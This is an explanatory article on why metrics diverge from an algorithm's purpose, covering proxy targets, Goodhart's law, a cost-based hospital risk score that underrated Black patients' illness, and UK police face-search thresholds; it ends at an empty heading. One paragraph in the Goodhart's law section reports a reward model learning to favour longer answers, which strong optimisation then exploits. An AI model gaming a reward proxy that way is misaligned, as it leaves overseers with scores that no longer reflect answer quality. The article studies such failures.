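# Why accuracy, speed and compute metrics can diverge from what an algorithm is for

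## What an algorithm is scored on and what it is for

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, for example a scan into a diagnosis, or a loan application into a yes or a no. Many algorithms that now make or inform decisions about people come from machine learning, in which a computer works out rules from past examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result is called a model. Developers judge models and other algorithms by metrics, which are numerical measures they choose in advance, such as the share of correct answers, the running time or the amount of computing used.

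An algorithm's purpose is what the people who commission it, use it or live with its decisions want from it, such as getting treatment to sick patients or catching benefit fraud without harassing honest claimants. A metric stands in for that purpose, usually because nobody can measure the purpose itself quickly or cheaply. A high score is therefore good only to the extent that the metric tracks the purpose. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) compares asking whether a model is good to asking whether a glass is good. The answer depends on what the glass is for, since a toddler's glass should not break and a glass for serving wine to the boss should impress the boss.

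### From a purpose to a number

Getting from an algorithm's purpose to a reported metric takes several choices. The first is which quality matters, such as a patient's need for care. Nobody can observe this kind of quality directly, and social scientists call it a construct. The second choice is the target variable, or label, which is the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that cares about creditworthiness and might predict missed loan payments. The missed payment is then a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. The third choice is the training objective, the error that the computer reduces as it adjusts the model. Last, the developers decide which metric to report.

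Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed one company through these choices during six months of fieldwork. The company, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and it wanted the dealers to keep buying. Its staff reasoned that dealers would stay if these "leads" were good, and that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the staff turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads. A score above 500 was thought to greatly improve a person's chances of getting a loan, so they made the task predicting who scored above 500. The models did slightly better than a coin flip at best, and the company halted the project. Even if a model had sorted people around a credit score of 500 with 95% accuracy, whether dealers renewed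 their contracts would still have depended on all of the staff's earlier assumptions.

The training objective is usually not the reported metric either. As Flores, Schiff and colleagues note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), developers rarely optimise accuracy directly. They train on substitutes such as squared error, largely because training makes small changes to the numbers inside a model in whichever direction reduces the error. Squared error shifts with each small change, while a count of right answers stays flat and then jumps.

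A metric can be a poor choice even when the target is sensible. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose target variables. One had built a program that scored school essays from one to six, and had tuned it to quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement and the most prominent metric in the literature. The model gave scores from two to five but almost never a six. Some students wrote 30 or more versions of an essay trying to get a perfect score. The team eventually switched to another metric, giving up some accuracy so that students had a chance of getting a six.

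That flaw came to light because students ran into it. A bad target is much harder to notice, because developers test a model on held-back examples with the same kind of label as the training examples. Passi and Barocas observe that if the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets, the score reflects how well the model predicts the label and doesn't show where the label is wrong. The mismatch can also be subtle. Tal (2023) argues in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* that healthcare decision makers typically want to predict what would happen under other circumstances. A doctor deciding whether to treat someone wants to know how the patient would fare untreated, but the records mostly show how patients fared with whatever treatment they got.

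Working habits add to the problem. Several of the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One used a cut-off of 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, to decide whether a project went ahead. They were more flexible about construct validity, which is how well the thing a model predicts captures what it is meant to measure, probably because validity does not come as a single number. Still, one interviewee dropped a model that predicted celiac test results with good accuracy after realising that the patients in the records had already looked sick to their doctors, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came into the clinic.

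### Accuracy, speed and compute

Most of the metrics that matter here belong to one of three families. One family, accuracy metrics, counts right and wrong answers. A yes-or-no prediction has four possible outcomes, and an invented example shows why it helps to count them separately. In a group of 10,000 people, 1 in 100 has a certain condition. One model always outputs "no". A second model uses the evidence and finds most of the people who are ill.

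| Outcome | Always "no" | Model that looks for the illness |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (ill, flagged) | 0 | 90 |
| False negatives (ill, missed) | 100 | 10 |
| False positives (healthy, flagged) | 0 | 490 |
| True negatives (healthy, not flagged) | 9,900 | 9,410 |
| Accuracy (both kinds of "true" ÷ 10,000) | 99% | 95% |

The useless model scores four points higher on accuracy. The other model's accuracy of 95% also hides a drawback, which is that 490 of the 580 people it flags are healthy. This happens because of the base rate, meaning how common the condition is in the group. An error rate of about 5% among 9,900 healthy people produces more flags than a success rate of 90% among 100 ill ones. If the model were used in a specialist clinic where one patient in five has the condition, and its error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would barely change, going from 95% to 94%, but the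 share of its flags that are correct would rise from about 16% to 82%.

Which of the two models is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. The one that screens for the illness finds 90 more ill people but raises 490 false alarms, so it is better if a missed case is more than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy gives both errors equal weight. Flores and colleagues formalize this by giving each false positive a weight of *c* and each false negative a weight of 1 − *c*, and calling the average weight per person *R*. Accuracy equals 1 − 2*R* when *c* is one half. In criminal sentencing, accuracy would count a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

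The same arithmetic applies to the threshold, the score above which a system acts. If a model's probabilities are reliable, the threshold with the least expected harm is *c* itself. Someone who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a *c* of 0.1 and should act on any risk above 10%. Choosing this seemingly technical setting therefore means judging how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other.

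Specialists already know this. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) told researchers not to use accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other, and *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) still gives much the same warning. Both recommend adding precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the model finds).

Speed metrics include running time, the delay before a user gets a response, and throughput, the number of requests a system handles per second. Improving one can worsen another. For example, a server that collects requests into batches may handle more of them per second but make each user wait longer. Compute metrics cover the number of arithmetic operations, the memory a program occupies, and the money or energy it uses. Unlike accuracy, speed and compute can be measured without a labelled dataset, and their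 units don't depend on who does the measuring. The problem is usually that these metrics omit something important, such as whether the faster or smaller program still does its job, and for whom.

Developers have good reasons to use all three kinds of metric. Once a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) exists, rerunning it takes little work, and other laboratories can repeat the test and compare systems from different developers. Measuring what happens to patients or claimants takes months, and the results may differ from town to town. *Building less-flawed metrics* is mostly about how metrics fail, but it credits them with making evaluation possible and with improvements in business, medicine and education.

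### What researchers have chosen to report

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) measured how far these numbers dominate. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked the more than 3,500 sentences that presented some property of the work as desirable. Performance came up in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%, but 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 4% argued rigorously for a link between the work and such a need. Two papers mentioned possible negative effects, and one of those two discussed them.

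One sentence in their sample covers all three families of metric, reporting that an image classifier beat the best earlier accuracy with 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) while running 6.1 times faster. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources. Many presented efficiency as a way to run larger models or use more data on the same hardware, which doesn't lower the electricity bill.

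These counts describe influential papers, which the team chose deliberately, and the coding involved judgement. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a given paper expressed, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. The papers also have a fair defence in the distinction Hutchinson and colleagues draw between evaluating a learning method and evaluating an application. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method beats an old one can reasonably compare accuracies on a standard dataset with no hospital or court in mind. A buyer who later treats the result as a forecast of what will happen in the hospital is making a mistake. In Hutchinson and colleagues' review of 200 papers on computer vision and language, most of the common metrics were somewhat insensitive to the kind of error a model made, and papers rarely broke results down by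 group.

More recent surveys suggest the habit has lasted. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for yes-or-no classifiers at ICML and also at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability.

Developers also report little about their models' social impacts. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers published with new models, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (full detail), on seven subjects including bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The average grade for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The grades measure disclosure, and companies may well run tests they don't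 publish. But one developer told the researchers that social impact evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary economics in 1975, warned that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people use it as a means of control. Marilyn Strathern, writing about how universities measure quality, gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* attributes the effect to how people react to being measured. Researchers whose livelihoods depend on publication counts change their behaviour to build a strong record, and the count becomes a worse measure of quality.

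A score can diverge from its purpose without any person reacting to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case involving a reward model, a program that learns to score answers in place of a human judge. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. This works tolerably well for ordinary answers, but selecting strongly for high scores makes answers longer without making them better.

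A metric can be a poor proxy from the start, or it can become one once something selects for it. People often invoke Goodhart's law for both, which blurs the difference. Police forces that want to predict crime often use arrests as the target, but arrests are a poor proxy even before any optimisation, because many crimes never lead to one and officers choose whom to arrest. Answer length, by contrast, was a decent guide to quality until something started selecting for it. One way to tell the two failures apart is to compare the metric with the purpose on cases that nobody has yet selected by the metric. If they already diverge there, the developers need a different target. If they diverge only among the top scorers, the target may be usable if the system optimises it less strongly, or if developers add a second measure that the system does not optimise.

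How bad the second kind of failure gets depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the gap between the measure and the true goal as a random quantity and study how closely the two stay correlated as the measure increases. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, that is, how often very large errors occur. Intuitively, picking the highest scorer from a big pool selects partly for merit and partly for luck in the measurement, so if very large errors are common enough, they account for many of the top scores.

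### When people disagree about the purpose

An algorithm often has no single, fixed purpose for a metric to match. College admissions officers want able students, but they also want a varied student body that contributes to campus life. A model that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour those who take easy classes. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, adds that decision makers and the people subject to their decisions may want different things from the same system.

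In "financial-aid leveraging", a college predicts how large a discount it would take to win each applicant. Passi and Barocas quote an example in which a $20,000 scholarship could pay the full tuition of one poor student. The same money split four ways might attract four wealthier students who pay the rest of their tuition themselves and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that predicted those responses perfectly would serve the college's finances very well, but a poor applicant who lost the scholarship could still object to the goal. Neither higher accuracy nor a better proxy would resolve that objection.

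Choosing a metric can make people state aims that rules drawn up by discussion can hide. The textbook chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing authorities, which put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, though helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities may have intended this, but they rarely recorded why. If they had been required to choose a target for a model to predict, they would have had to say what they were trying to achieve, and others could have challenged it. But a written target does not always make the aim clear. A health system that predicts the cost of care instead of the need for it may have chosen a poor proxy for health, or it may be trying to save money, for which cost is an accurate measure.

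## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated health needs extra primary-care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their care. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, these scores cover roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used scoring algorithms. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

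### How the score selected patients

The study used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's results, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the target variable and data on what later happened to the patients.

For each patient, the algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, and predicted total medical spending in the following year. The inputs included age and sex but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary-care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

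Obermeyer and colleagues looked for bias by checking the score's calibration across races. Calibration, one of several competing definitions of fairness, requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome regardless of group. If *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome and E means an average, the condition is E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]. Whether a score passes depends on what *Y* is, so the team ran the check once with the next year's costs and once with the patients' health.

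Black and White patients with the same score had similar later costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on earlier research, the difference in HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, was large enough to imply a 30% difference in death rates.

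### Why accurate cost predictions underrated illness

The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients. The gap was still $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

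Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even with insurance, poorer patients can find it hard to travel to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Discrimination and distrust of doctors may also reduce the care Black patients get. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

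To see how this affects a score, suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of care a year for a White patient but $2,000 for a Black patient, and a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted spending is at least $10,000.

| Chronic conditions | White patient's spending | Black patient's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $7,500 | $6,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 5 | $12,500 | $10,000 |

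Now suppose the model predicts each of these amounts to the dollar. If a White patient and a Black patient each have four conditions, only the White patient gets help. The Black patient would need a fifth condition to reach the same score. Checking the predictions against the next year's bills would show no errors for either group, yet Black patients at any given score have 25% more conditions than White patients, because 2,500 ÷ 2,000 = 1.25. Better cost prediction can't close that gap, since the predictions are already perfect.

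The model can do this without data on race because its inputs include last year's bills. A patient who got little care last year will probably get little next year, and a model trained to predict costs learns that pattern.

Comparing average costs would not have revealed the problem either, because Black patients in the study cost more than White patients overall, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they were also much sicker, averaging 1.90 active conditions compared with 1.20.

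### What a different target would change

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how many more Black patients would have been selected without the disparity. They replaced a healthier White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

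This increase is the study's best-known result. It comes from a simulation that compared patients by the conditions they turned out to have, which no model knows in advance. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black ones, so a very sick White patient below the line never moved up. A real model would probably produce a smaller change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) misreads the result by attributing the increase to changing the target from cost to illness, when the simulation did not involve training a new model.

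In a separate experiment, the team trained three new models without race as an input, varying only the target variable. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in data the team had held back from training.

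| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The group selected by the chronic-conditions model also had about 40% more of the hospital's chronic illness than the group selected by the total-cost model, so Obermeyer and colleagues slightly overstate the similarity when they call the three models' predictive performance notably similar. A hospital that wanted to find sick people would have had reason to prefer the chronic-conditions model even without considering race.

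Doctors reviewed many of the patients but barely corrected the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised their share to 26.9%.

After the team finished its analysis, it contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84% by the paper's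 counts, although an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives the figure as 86%.

### The case for predicting cost

Cost was a reasonable choice because sicker people tend to cost more and, as Obermeyer points out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, cost data are widely available and need no cleaning. The choice was also standard. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies used similar algorithms.

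Care programmes exist partly to save money. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that some developers predict cost because they want to reduce total spending.

This defence is weaker for total cost than it first appears. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and save money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. A health system that wanted to save money would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment, the patients selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the patients selected by the total-cost model. The share of Black patients was also about one and a half times as high in the avoidable-cost group as in the total-cost group.

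### Whether label bias can be fixed

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded target and the outcome that people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix it without a new statistical technique, by putting effort and expertise into producing better labels. In their later guide, the Algorithmic Bias Playbook, they write that in their experience, algorithms aimed at the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that aim at the right target and miss it for some groups (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021).

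The repair is good evidence that a better label can help, but the 84% figure probably overstates its effect. The new target included a prediction of patients' chronic conditions, and the team then measured the remaining bias in chronic conditions, which gave the new model an advantage on that test. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) warns that removing racial bias from one proxy for health doesn't guarantee its absence from others.

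A count of chronic conditions can have label bias too, because a condition usually enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates this with diabetes, using a survey in which everyone took a blood test and reported whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them. A model trained only on the doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk for every group, with especially large errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of their illnesses as a result, the real gap in health was larger than 26.3%.

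*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also supports a limited version of the claim. It compares cost and chronic conditions as prediction targets, using a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was significant when the target was cost and disappeared when it was chronic conditions, but differences remained among lower-risk patients.

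Developers often have no better label to switch to, as when they use arrests to predict crime. Researchers have proposed giving some training examples more weight or adjusting the training objective to allow for errors in the labels. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) points out that these corrections rest on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels, which may not hold in practice. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) makes a similar point and calls some measurement bias inevitable.

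Another option is to leave out some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other on only the 128 inputs about current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model would have enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

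The invented example above shows why this can work. If the model's only input were the number of conditions, it would predict the same spending for both patients with four conditions, somewhere between $8,000 and $10,000. It would predict cost less accurately but would rank people by illness.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule for when to drop an input. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y*′ the proxy, *X* the inputs that stay in the model and *Z* the input that might be dropped. If *Z* is correlated with *Y* and *Y*′ in opposite directions among people with the same *X*, then leaving *Z* out improves predictions of *Y*, at least when the model's prediction is linear in *Z*. The same holds if *Z* is uncorrelated with *Y* among people with the same *X*, provided the model was using *Z*. A patient's past spending might be close to this second case, because among equally sick patients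 it helps predict next year's spending but may add little to a prediction of next year's health.

This qualifies the Playbook's advice that a biased proxy will produce a biased algorithm whatever the inputs, because the inputs can at least change how biased it is. The rule is difficult to apply because it depends on how an input relates to the true outcome, and developers who use a proxy often have no data on that. They may have to collect the true outcome for a small sample of people or test a range of plausible assumptions. A review by Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, concludes that label bias is fixable "at least in some circumstances", which fits this evidence better than the original claim.

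### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness might select the wrong patients, because the sickest patients may not be the ones a care programme would help most. Suppose the programme would lower one patient's chance of going into hospital next year from 60% to 55%, and another's from 30% to 15%. The second patient would benefit three times as much, but a score based on illness or expected cost would probably rank the first higher.

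Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the people with the greatest needs will benefit the most, in order to turn a difficult question about cause and effect into a simpler prediction problem. Their study doesn't test this assumption, and predicting illness instead of cost still relies on it.

Benefit is hard to use as a target because it is the difference between how a patient would do with the programme and without it, and only one of these happens. Tal argues that better labels can solve the problem of a poor proxy such as cost, but can't completely solve the problem of needing to know what would have happened otherwise. A health system could estimate the average benefit for different kinds of patient by allocating some places at random and comparing the results, but this would take time and mean turning away some people who seem to need help.

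Coots and colleagues argue that developers should judge health algorithms by the good they do. They built two models of diabetes risk from survey data on about 18,000 people, one with race as an input and one without. The model without race was badly miscalibrated, but using race improved the estimated overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%, because 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models. Most of the others were close to the risk threshold for screening, where screening does about as much good as harm. The calculation was a simplified illustration and left out any harm from using race itself.

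A target based on benefit can also bring back label bias. One lung cancer model predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have shorter average life expectancies, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and where people live. Coots and colleagues warn that such a model may partly predict those conditions instead of how well screening works. People can also disagree about the aim, since some would give priority to the sickest patients even if others would gain more.

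### Scores and rules since 2019

Predicting future medical expenses is still a common strategy for choosing patients for these programmes, according to Coots and colleagues. Some newer scores predict more than cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* describes a model that predicts both cost and non-emergency visits to acute care for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its developers checked both predictions for racial bias.

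What heart-risk calculators predict has also changed. The early Framingham score predicted only coronary heart disease, so it left out heart failure, which Black Americans had at higher rates. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure. They also leave out race, as do recent versions of widely used calculators for kidney function and for the chances of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The care-programme score never used race, so removing it would not have helped there.

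*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that the 2019 algorithm broke no regulator's rules. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination, including by race, through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Health providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology reported that HHS had reorganised and taken down several online compliance resources, which made its enforcement plans less clear.

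A federal court struck down parts of the rule in October 2025, but only as far as they concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

The following month, however, HHS announced the end of disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law that bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The Department of Justice had made the same change to its own regulations in December 2025. The HHS change took effect immediately and without a public comment period, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. The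 care-programme score did not use race, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe its bias as an unintended result of reasonable choices. A hospital using a similar score today would still be subject to the ban on discriminating through clinical tools, but it is less clear that an unintended disparity would violate that ban.

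## A police face search that was 99% accurate and misidentified some groups far more often

Face recognition software has a much better target variable than the hospital risk score did, because it estimates whether two photographs show the same person, which is what a detective with a picture of a suspect wants to know. In tests, the British police's software found the right person about 99% of the time if that person was in the database. But if the person wasn't there, it sometimes returned somebody else, and it did this far more often for some groups than for others.

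### How a search works

Police run a retrospective face search after a crime, when they have a picture of someone they can't name, perhaps from CCTV or a doorbell camera. A trained operator compares the picture with the Police National Database's custody photographs, which police take of people they detain. The database holds about 19 million of them, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned.

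The software turns each face into a numerical template and scores how similar two templates are. A search returns the highest-scoring photographs and leaves out any below a threshold. The operator looks through the results and passes a likely match to the investigating officer, who should find other evidence before acting on it.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested this software, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, including phone pictures and selfies. The database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It also included a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches, but not in another 3,914.

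NPL measured two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return at least one person. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it also returns somebody for every suspect who isn't in the database, so NPL tried several thresholds.

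| Threshold | Right person returned, all volunteers | Right person returned, Black volunteers | Wrong person returned, all volunteers | Wrong person returned, Black women | Wrong person returned, White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 99.2% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
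| 0.90 | 91.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

### Breaking the rates down by group

At a threshold of 0.80, the software found the right person in 99.0% of searches overall and returned a wrong one in 2.7%. But the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women.

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a metric separately for each group as well as for everyone together. In face analysis, it goes back largely to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. *Gender Shades* tested commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph, compared the results for each combination of gender and skin tone, and found the most errors for darker-skinned women. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study led NIST, the American standards institute, to start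 measuring how face recognition differs between groups.

Combining gender and ethnicity matters in NPL's results too. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black volunteers, but 0.4% for Black men. Analysing gender and ethnicity separately would have shown a problem for women and for Black people, but not that Black women accounted for most of it.

The choice of metric matters just as much. At 0.80, the software found the right person slightly more often for Black volunteers (99.2%) than for White ones (98.7%). An evaluator who compared the groups only on this rate would have missed that the software misidentified some groups far more often.

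These figures are imprecise because the groups were small. NPL tested 60 Black women, and their false positive rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The White women's rate has a standard error about as large as the rate itself, so the ratio of 99 to 1 between the two rates is unreliable. But the gap between White volunteers and the other groups is too large to be chance.

### What a higher threshold gains and costs

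Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated false positives for every group in the test, but the search missed more people who were in the database. The share of searches that found the right person fell from 99.0% to 91.9% overall, from 99.2% to 86.9% for Black volunteers and from 98.9% to 83.0% for Black men. Black women had the most false positives at 0.80, while Black men had the most missed matches at 0.90.

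Suppose police run 2,000 searches and the suspect is in the database for exactly half of them. The table applies NPL's rates to the move from 0.80 to 0.90. Each row after the first shows the result if all 2,000 suspects came from one group.

| Suspects | Right matches lost | False leads avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All volunteers | 71 | 27 |
| Asian women | 23 | 30 |
| Asian men | 6 | 53 |
| Black women | 93 | 99 |
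| Black men | 159 | 4 |
| White women | 65 | 1 |
| White men | 83 | 0 |

Overall, the higher threshold is better only if a false lead is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a missed match. For searches involving Asian men, it is better even if a false lead is much less serious than a missed match. For those involving Black men, police would lose 159 correct matches to avoid four false leads. Developers can try to equalise error rates between groups, but someone would still have to judge how bad each kind of error is.

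The two errors also harm different people. A false lead can make an innocent person in the database a suspect, while a missed match can deny a victim justice and leave an offender free to attack someone else. Setting the threshold therefore means balancing the risk to innocent people against the chance of catching offenders. It also matters how often the person sought is in the database, because a search for someone who isn't there can only produce false leads.

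A threshold between the two would have been a better compromise on these images. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would have lost 16 correct matches in the example and avoided 25 false leads. The false positive rate for Black women would have fallen from 9.9% to 1.2%.

### Why police reversed the change

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published NPL's results. Citing documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The change also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the decision was reversed the following month.

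The forces' complaint relied on a weak metric, because a possible match counts as a lead whether or not it is the right person. A system that returns more wrong faces therefore produces more leads. The fall from 56% to 14% could mean that the higher threshold mainly removed false matches, or that it removed many correct ones. To tell which, police would need to know how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person.

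NPL's test can't settle this either, because most of its pictures were sharp and showed the whole face. In that test, even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in every 100 correct matches, a much smaller fall than the forces saw. Real CCTV images are often worse, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, notes that face recognition is worse at identifying people from them. If blurry pictures get lower scores even when the match is correct, a high threshold will discard many good leads.

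The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. In its summary of the test, the Home Office wrote that at the operational setting the software would return a match in "over 99%" of searches if the right person was in the database. It gave no false positive rate, saying only that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". On NPL's figures, a rate of over 99% implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.75, more than a third of searches for Black women who weren't in the database returned someone else.

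The Information Commissioner's Office, the data regulator, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it said it was disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### Leads, checks and missed suspects

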